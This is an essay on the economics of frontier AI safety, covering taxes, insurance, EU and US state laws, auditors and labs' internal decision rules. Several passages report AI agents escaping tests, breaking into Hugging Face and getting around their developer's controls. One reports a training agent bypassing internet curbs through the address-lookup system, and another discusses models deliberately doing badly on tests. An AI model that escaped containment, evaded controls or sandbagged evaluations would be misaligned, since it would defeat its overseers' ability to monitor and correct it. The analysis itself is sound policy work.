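To set this tax, a regulator would have to know how much the safeguard lowers the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, identify a further difficulty. Developers may be more optimistic than the public, and regulators can't observe what developers believe. Suppose society expects a model to do $10 billion of harm, its developer expects only $1 billion, and releasing it would earn $5 billion. If the government taxes the actual harm afterwards, the developer expects to pay $1 billion and releases the model. An advance tax of $10 billion would stop the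 release.

In an economic model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can try an AI system on a limited group before releasing it. A larger group is more likely to reveal the dangers but also exposes more outsiders to harm. They find that an advance tax can correct the final decision on release but may lead to too much testing. They assume that the developer expects the results to reassure the public more than the public expects. The developer may therefore count on a successful test to reduce its tax, and run a larger test than society would want.

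Guerreiro and colleagues prefer approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows the release or requires a test on a set number of users. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether to permit full release or withdraw the system. The regulator then doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, but it still has to judge the harm. They also assume that withdrawing an AI system stops its harm, which would not be true if the system had already helped someone make a weapon.

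### Compulsory insurance

Another proposal is to require labs to carry insurance, perhaps under a law like the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The panel that Keith reported on discussed this act, which requires operators of American nuclear reactors to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute to a second fund. The two layers provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability to roughly that amount.

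For a small company such as Character.AI, compulsory insurance could ensure that victims receive some money. It would also give an insurer a reason to examine the product before launch. For a large lab, copying the nuclear law in full could make matters worse because that law caps liability. A lab that would otherwise owe $1 trillion would owe only $16 billion, so the safeguard that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save it $16 million a year in expected damages instead of $1 billion. Legislators could require insurance without capping liability.

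Insurance can also make a lab less careful if the premium is the same however careful the lab is, because the insurer pays for accidents and the lab saves nothing by preventing them. Compulsory insurance therefore helps safety only if insurers can offer enough cover and can tell a safe lab from a dangerous one.

### What insurers will cover

OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Oregon alone now demands almost seven times as much. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the same report, adds that OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks. A captive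 makes it easier to save for claims, but no outsider judges the risk unless the captive buys further insurance elsewhere.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Such warnings are weak evidence on their own, but the reluctance of OpenAI's insurers supports this one.

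Businesses that use AI face a similar problem with ordinary policies. Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover it by accident. Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded hacking from general policies and then covered it separately.

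Cyber insurance also shows how insurers can improve safety. When ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. The insurers had learned from many claims which precautions worked. They could learn about prompt injection in the same way, because attacks are frequent and the losses often modest. They have no such record for an AI catastrophe, so they would have to base any premium largely on expert opinion.

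### Whether premiums follow measured safety

Some insurers already consider how well an AI product performs. Munich Re has insured against AI systems performing worse than promised since 2018, and it examines a system's performance before offering terms. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate also ties its insurance to that certificate. These policies mostly cover particular products and the businesses that use them. No insurer appears to have published frontier-lab premiums that vary with measured safety, although private contracts may contain such terms.

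An insurer that did this would have an advantage over the publishers of safety grades, because it would lose money if a lab gamed its tests. It could also price safeguards separately. Suppose it offered a $3 million discount for better monitoring and a $1 million discount for a longer test before release, and each safeguard cost the lab $2 million. The lab would buy the monitoring and skip the longer test.

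The discounts would be too small for the gravest risks. On a $300 million policy, lowering the annual chance of a total loss by 0.1 percentage points saves the insurer an average of $300,000 a year, so it is unlikely to offer a much larger discount. The same reduction in the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe is worth $10 billion a year to society. A lab that cared about the public could still infer the 0.1-point reduction from the discount and multiply it by the full harm. But a safeguard that prevents ordinary claims may do little to prevent a catastrophe, and an insurer whose losses are capped at $300 million has no reason to check whether it does.

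## Regulation and outside audits

When insurers can't price a risk, a government can require a safeguard. Most safety regulation works this way, by setting a minimum standard that every firm has to meet. But a lab can't use that standard to judge how much more is worth doing, as it could with a price.

Suppose a law requires AI models to block at least 95% of jailbreak attempts in an official test. A lab whose model blocks 93% has to improve it, but the law gives a lab at 96% no reason to reach 98%, even if that would cost only $10 million. If the government instead charged labs $50 million for each percentage point of attempts that succeed, the lab at 96% would make the improvement because it would save $100 million in charges. The lab at 93% would pay the charge rather than improve if two more points would cost it $1 billion, and that would be the right choice if $50 million a point reflects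 the harm.

But as with a tax on expected harm, nobody knows the right charge for the gravest AI risks. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed standard can work better than a charge when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost and the harm climbs steeply once firms fall short. For example, a bridge that is slightly too weak may collapse. A standard can also restrain a lab that could never pay for a catastrophe, if the regulator can stop the lab in time.

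### What current laws require

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, says they must also monitor the models after release and have outside experts test them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Act sets no limit on how often a model may fail a test, so providers must judge what is adequate, and the regulator may later disagree.

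Three American states have laws built on a shared template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third, after California and New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, the heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Such a lab must:

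- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, by default every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies.

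The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

The internal summaries are useful because they cover dangers that customers never see. But each lab writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds. A lab that does three weeks of testing has broken the law if it promised four, but has complied if it promised two. The law therefore gives labs a reason to promise less. Publicity may counteract this, since a lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

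The definition of an incident also leaves gaps. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, and there is no sign it did $1 billion of damage. Under the Illinois law, OpenAI would probably have had to report such an event only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act also makes large developers register and help pay for its administration, but that neither New York nor California requires an audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes labs publish a framework and report incidents. In September 2026, California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

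| Law | Outside checks | Largest fine for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside experts must test the most capable models, according to Virkkunen | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
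| California SB 813 | Voluntary audits by firms that the state has approved | None for going without an audit |

### What a breach costs

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the Illinois limits and explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Anthropic's revenue is about $35 billion a year, or roughly $1 million every 15 minutes. If a lab had promised in its framework to run the $200 million classifier from the earlier example and then dropped it, the state would have to prove nearly 70 separate violations a year to make the decision unprofitable, so most of the deterrent must come from the publicity of a court case or from lawsuits under other laws.

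European fines are much larger. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a limit of 3% of turnover, or $1.05 billion for a lab with revenue of $35 billion. Even so, a lab that cared only about money would keep the $200 million classifier only if it expected at least a 19% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine. The alternative limit of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

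According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider also risks a fine if it gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model. That risk makes hiding a problem more expensive, which few other signals do.

The Commission has a stronger power than fining. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If a lab earned a fifth of its $35 billion annual revenue in Europe, a year's ban would cost it $7 billion. But a ban would deprive European businesses of a tool they rely on, so labs may doubt that the Commission would impose one over a moderate lapse.

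### European enforcement so far

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

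In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies the office was questioning about safety. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes a legal dispute that could decide how much the Act does for containment. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were still being tested. A Commission official said the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, but not during testing. On that reading, a lab can test carelessly without breaking the Act unless an agent escapes and affects that market.

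On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that her office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the labs themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission was still gathering information, though she pointed out that it could open investigations. A lab setting its monitoring budget in late 2026 therefore knew the largest possible fine but had no example of what the regulator would punish.

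### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Regulators must also decide whether to regulate the lab or the businesses that build on its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule for those businesses alone can lower safety. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a lab first makes its AI safer at its own expense. A specialist, such as a company that makes software for hospitals, then improves the AI's safety further and sells the product. The two share the revenue, which is higher for safer products.

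Suppose each unit of safety brings in $1 billion, the two companies share revenue equally, and adding x units of safety costs a company x² billion dollars. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units. The product then has 0.5 units of safety and earns $500 million. Each company receives $250 million and keeps $187.5 million after its safety costs.

A regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. The specialist must meet this standard whatever the lab does, so the lab stops spending on safety. The specialist pays for all 0.49 units itself and has no reason to add more. The product ends up less safe than before, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit.

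| Rule | Safety added by the lab | Safety of the product | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $187.5 million | $187.5 million |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | $245 million | $4.9 million |
| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | $414 million | $0 |
| Lab must add 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | $125 million | $312.5 million |
| Lab must add 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $250 million | $250 million |

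The loss of safety can be larger than in this example. With the same numbers, a standard of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. Any standard below 0.375 would have no effect, because the lab would earn more by continuing as before. A standard of 0.5 or higher cannot make the product less safe than it would be without regulation, but it can still hurt the specialist, because the lab contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business.

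Rules for both companies prevent the lab from leaving the work to the specialist. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. They could not have reached this result through informal promises, because once the lab had done its share, the specialist would have saved money by doing less than it promised. Regulation makes both promises credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask to be regulated.

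This result assumes that customers pay for safety. If a lab's revenue did not depend on safety at all, the lab would have spent nothing on it in the first place, and a weak rule could not make it spend less. The danger is therefore greatest for properties such as reliability, which customers pay for, and smaller for weapons screening, unless a lab was paying for the screening to protect its reputation. The result also depends on how the specialist responds to the lab's work. Weak rules do not backfire in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where businesses make up for any shortfall themselves.

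The EU AI Act covers both AI labs and businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring. US state laws on frontier models apply only to the labs.

### Private regulators that compete for labs

Governments may not know enough to write good detailed rules for AI. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that they set the goals and let private regulators work out how to reach them. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Their system would work as follows:

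1. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators after testing whether their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must hire one of them, and may switch to another.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them.
5. The government checks the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator that fails.

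Suppose one regulator can keep accidents below the limit with inspections that cost a carmaker $20 million a year, and another can do it for $5 million by analysing data from the cars. The carmaker will hire the second, which gives regulators a reason to invent cheaper methods. Prices would then help carmakers choose how to achieve a given level of safety, but the government would still have to set that level.

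One objection is that labs would hire the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield take this seriously and discuss credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies issuing the bonds have paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later became nearly worthless. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's gave more optimistic ratings than its competitors and recovered.

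Clark and Hadfield reply that private regulators would not be free to compete by lowering safety, because the government would measure the results and revoke the licences of any that missed the target. Rivals would also have a reason to report cheating. The government could concentrate on five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand AI companies. American officials never had as much control over the rating agencies, and for years they were forbidden to regulate the agencies' methods.

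This reply requires the government to supervise whoever does the checks. Clark and Hadfield themselves describe how American aviation officials delegated safety checks to Boeing's own staff before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. In 2014, one official was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such checks in the industry and reviewed the work of nine. A more encouraging example is a programme in which private auditors inspect makers of medical devices for five countries. Officials accompany some of the audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711 in about 20 months, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to tell how well the programme worked.

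Frontier AI is a harder case than cars or medical devices. A government can count car accidents, but if no AI-assisted biological attack has happened, it can't tell a good regulator from a lucky one. The government would have to test regulators in other ways, such as hiring experts to attack the models they had approved. There are also few frontier labs, and Clark and Hadfield admit that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. If one regulator supervised two of the three leading labs, revoking its licence would disrupt much of the industry, so a threat to do so might not be believable.

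*Both eyes open* (2023) warns that if the government paid private regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour, strict regulators would earn nothing for their effort, because the labs they oversee would behave well. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

### What California has adopted

SB 813 resembles this proposal but is much weaker. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 how to approve "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency must set out when it would suspend or remove an organization. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), shows that an earlier draft would have created a state commission for AI safety. The final law leaves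 the work to an existing agency instead.

The law does not require labs to hire a verifier, and verifiers cannot fine labs or order changes. The state also sets no required safety outcome. The grounds for removing a verifier include dishonesty, conflicts of interest and failure to follow standards, but not specifically a poor safety record among its clients. A lab that passes an audit may cite it in court as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so the audit's value to the lab depends largely on how judges and juries weigh it.

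AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. California is therefore preparing to approve auditors, but it does not require audits. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. A state that both licensed auditors and required audits would come closer to what Clark and Hadfield proposed, though it would still need to set outcomes.

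### Who pays the evaluators and what they can see

In Illinois, the lab chooses and pays its auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's result. California's rules for approved verifiers are similar. These rules prevent the most obvious form of bribery, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract.

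An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and that the factories reduced their pollution. Illinois will charge large labs a share of the cost of running its law. It could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

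Donations can also fund outside audits. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, has said that it relies on donations and does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, although labs have given it free use of their models. Relying on donations removes the financial pressure, but a lab that dislikes METR's findings can still refuse it access next time.

An Illinois auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies away. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's conclusions. The public receives only a redacted report. The auditor mainly checks whether the lab followed its own framework, so a lab with a weak framework can pass even if its model is dangerous.

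In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, an idea that Dario Amodei set out in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An evaluator inside a lab could watch training runs and internal tests as they happen, and might have noticed the gaps in monitoring that OpenAI found only after its agents had escaped. This could help with containment and alignment, the areas of safety that customers see least.

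The independence of such evaluators will depend on who can dismiss them, whether they can publish without the lab's permission, and whether employees may speak to them freely, which was at issue in the dismissals at OpenAI. A lab could include the arrangement in its safety framework. Breaking it would then violate Illinois law from 2028, although the first fine could not exceed $1 million.

### Whether large labs want rules that hurt their rivals

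Critics suspect that large labs ask for regulation because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and said that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Virkkunen has also suggested that companies' warnings about their own technology may be partly marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

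Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also said that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. The first answer is incomplete because start-ups that train competing models are Anthropic's rivals. The second is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic also both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and its heaviest duties fall on them and a few other large companies.

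Fixed costs can still favour the largest labs. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, but only 0.014% for one with revenue of $35 billion. A lab may also support a mild law in the hope of avoiding a strict one. Complying with the Illinois law costs little for a lab that already publishes a safety framework, so supporting it is weak evidence that the lab would accept a rule that delayed its next model.

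Regulation that a lab wants for selfish reasons can also serve the public. Anthropic, for example, introduced its 30-day data-retention rule to monitor for attackers. If a law had required every lab to do similar monitoring, the rule would not have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Possible victims would have gained too, because attackers could not have avoided the monitoring by switching to another company's model.

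## How a lab decides without a price

Even a strict law leaves many choices to the lab. For example, the lab must decide whether another month of testing is worth the delay, because no customer or regulator will decide for it. Labs can agree in advance which test results call for which safeguards, or set aside a fixed share of staff and computing power for safety. They could also put their own dollar value on harm to outsiders, or ask forecasters to predict the effects of releasing a model.

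### Capability thresholds

A lab sets a capability threshold by deciding in advance what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards, so that the lab doesn't have to debate the question when a model reaches that point.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model is Critical if, for example, it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and must halt development until it has specified them.

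A test result leads to a decision in these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, chosen beforehand, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper tests, such as laboratory trials.
3. If the model has crossed it, staff list the ways in which the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and set a level of effectiveness that each safeguard must reach.
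4. The group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough and recommends release, more evaluation or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

This procedure can produce a decision before any harm occurs, which lawsuits can't do. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number, so a team could not use it to decide whether blocking 98% of jailbreaks instead of 96% is worth $10 million. The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fake nude pictures of strangers fall far short of that, so OpenAI must handle them under other policies.

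Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to make it perform better. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, the company plans either to find a test that gets around this or to assume a high score as a precaution.

Anthropic introduced the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the policy's first serious test, in May 2025. Evaluators had found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, so Anthropic released it with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without customers having to ask for them.

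But Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define Level 4, including detailed warning signs, before it trained a Level 3 model. By May 2025 it had published capability thresholds for Level 4 but not the warning signs. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A lab that sets its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient, often with no penalty beyond a critical article.

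State laws that punish a lab for breaking its published framework may not help much here, because OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. States may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a lab's voluntary document.

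### When a rival has weaker safeguards

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly admit that it is adjusting its requirements. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

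Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

A rival's carelessness can be a good reason to spend less on preventing misuse. Suppose OpenAI had the only model that could help with a certain kind of attack, and screening requests for that help prevented $100 million of expected harm a year. If a rival then released an equally capable model without screening, and 80% of the attackers OpenAI turned away used that model instead, OpenAI's screening would prevent only $20 million of expected harm a year.

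The same reasoning does not apply to containment. If a rival's agents escape from their tests, OpenAI's agents can do just as much damage by escaping from theirs. Yet OpenAI may adjust its safeguards for a whole area, such as cybersecurity, including those against both malicious users and misaligned models. A better clause would let a rival's conduct affect only the safeguards that attackers can avoid by switching to a rival's model.

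### Fixed budgets

A lab can protect safety work from the pressure of the next launch by giving it a fixed share of resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control superhuman AI. The company disbanded the team in May 2024. That month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to that share. For most of a year, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

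Checking OpenAI's 5 to 10% shift of resources towards safety in September 2026 would require knowing the starting point and what the company counts as safety. Anthropic's latest figure is more concrete. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

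thezvi takes Anthropic's headcount from its prospectus, about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so 100 people are roughly 2% of the staff. The headcount is fairly trustworthy because investors could sue over a false one. The transfer itself rests on an essay by Dario Amodei. Some of the work would also be worthwhile for a company with no interest in the public. Protecting a model from theft keeps it away from criminals, but also from competitors.

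A budget doesn't show which projects deserve the money or how large the total should be. A lab that spends 10% of its computing on safety may waste some of it in a quiet year and need three times as much when a model learns to hack. A bigger share also doesn't fully make up for speed, as Gan's calculations on the race between labs showed.

### Shadow prices

A shadow price is a value that an organisation assigns internally to something without a market price. A lab could, for example, treat every dollar of expected harm to outsiders as if it were a dollar of its own costs. Suppose it is considering three tools, with these invented figures:

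| Tool | Yearly cost | Outside harm averted | Net value at a shadow price of $1 | Lowest shadow price that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | $20 million | $100 million | $80 million | $0.20 |
| Longer tests before release | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million | $0.83 |
| An extra classifier | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million | $2.00 |

At a shadow price of one dollar per dollar of harm, the lab buys the monitoring and the longer tests but not the classifier. If it valued each dollar of harm to others at only 50 cents, it would buy only the monitoring. A lab that considered only revenue would in effect use a shadow price of zero and buy none of the three. Unlike a threshold or a budget, this method ranks options at the margin.

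The decision depends heavily on the estimates of harm. The longer tests stop being worthwhile if the lab has overestimated their benefit by more than 20%. If it has overestimated the benefit tenfold, they avert only $6 million of harm and lose $44 million. The monitoring would still be worth buying if the lab had overestimated its benefit by a factor of four, but not by a factor of ten. A sensible lab could therefore buy the monitoring straight away, and would work on improving its estimate for the longer tests.

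The tools may also overlap. If the monitoring already prevents half the harm that longer tests would avert, the tests avert only another $30 million of harm, and the lab should not pay $50 million for them.

Companies already use shadow prices for greenhouse gases. Some add a notional cost per tonne of emissions when they compare investments. Microsoft has charged its own divisions a real fee since 2012, and raised it to $15 a tonne in 2019. The fee makes an energy-saving cooling system look cheaper to the manager choosing one, although no customer pays extra for it.

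Carbon is much easier to price than AI risk. A company can measure its emissions reasonably well, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But estimates of that damage differ widely. The US Environmental Protection Agency put it at about $190 a tonne in 2023, nearly four times the $51 the government had been using. Both figures are far above Microsoft's $15 fee, which suggests that companies may choose a price they find acceptable. AI risk has no common unit like the tonne, so a lab would have to estimate the harm separately for each safeguard, and the people who know enough to do it may also want the model to launch.

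No lab appears to have published a shadow price for harm to outsiders. Publishing one would at least let critics argue about the number, and would make it harder for the lab to change its estimates to suit each decision.

### Forecasts with and without a release

Forecasters could supply some of the missing estimates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects how likely they think it is. To help decide whether to release a model, a lab could open two markets on whether the model will cause a serious incident within a year, one that applies if the lab releases it in January and one that applies if the lab holds it back. The lab would cancel and refund all trades in the market whose condition wasn't met.

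Suppose a contract that pays $100 if a serious incident occurs costs $3 in the first market and $1 in the second. Traders then put the chance of an incident at 3% with the release and 1% without it. If an incident would cause $5 billion of damage, the release adds $100 million of expected harm, which the lab could compare with the profit it would lose by waiting. A panel of experts could estimate the same two probabilities without trading.

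The comparison can go badly wrong, because the decision itself reveals something about the model. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is sound and a 20% chance that it has a dangerous flaw:

| Model | Chance of an incident if released | Chance of an incident if held back |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1% | 0.5% |
| Flawed | 20% | 5% |

Holding the model back makes an incident less likely in either case, though agents could still escape during internal use. But if forecasters know that the lab will test the model and release it only if it is sound, they might correctly forecast a 1% chance of an incident if the lab releases it and a 5% chance if the lab holds it back. Someone who read these forecasts as the effects of each choice would wrongly conclude that holding the model back makes an incident more likely.

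The lab could reduce the problem by giving forecasters all its test results before they answer. It could also let chance decide a few releases, so that the decision revealed nothing about the model, but nobody should do that with a model that might be dangerous. A panel can answer as if a coin toss will decide, but only one of its two forecasts can ever be checked against a result, so it is hard to learn whether the panel is good at this.

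Prediction markets are also poorly suited to catastrophes, because a trader who correctly predicts one may not survive to collect the winnings. They work better for frequent events. In 2015, the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz reported that forecasts from internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company had up to 25% lower squared error than expert forecasts. A lab could start by using them to forecast something like the number of successful prompt injections in a month.

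OpenAI uses forecasts for a narrower purpose. If it expects a model to reach a Critical capability, its framework requires extra safeguards before the model gets there. OpenAI is then forecasting what the model will be able to do, not the incidents that would follow from a release. No lab appears to have published a pair of forecasts like those in the example, or said that it based a release on them.

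### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face intrusion and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking skills. Because a harmful incident and a capability threshold both contributed to the decision, we cannot tell whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to pause. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

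OpenAI said this had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It mentioned significant costs and delays but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the activity being monitored. Anthropic had worked hard to reduce the overhead of its misuse classifiers to about 1%. OpenAI accepted a much larger percentage to monitor models during training and testing, where no customer pays for it.

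The threshold gave OpenAI less guidance on how much to do. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Its framework required it to halt development only until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter rules, let the Astra work that met them continue, and kept a significant number of other tasks on hold. It began releasing the model less than a month later. OpenAI itself judged whether the new rules were strict enough to satisfy the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was by then revising the framework itself.

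A much smaller incident led to the next pause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it reached a public chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. After getting an answer to a test question about France's capital, the agent sent 18 more questions. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

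The questions probably harmed nobody. No court would have awarded damages, no insurer would have paid a claim, and customers would not have noticed. Yet OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

OpenAI acted this time because its safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, of the kind used by operators of aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs should need such documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits that its own safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation.

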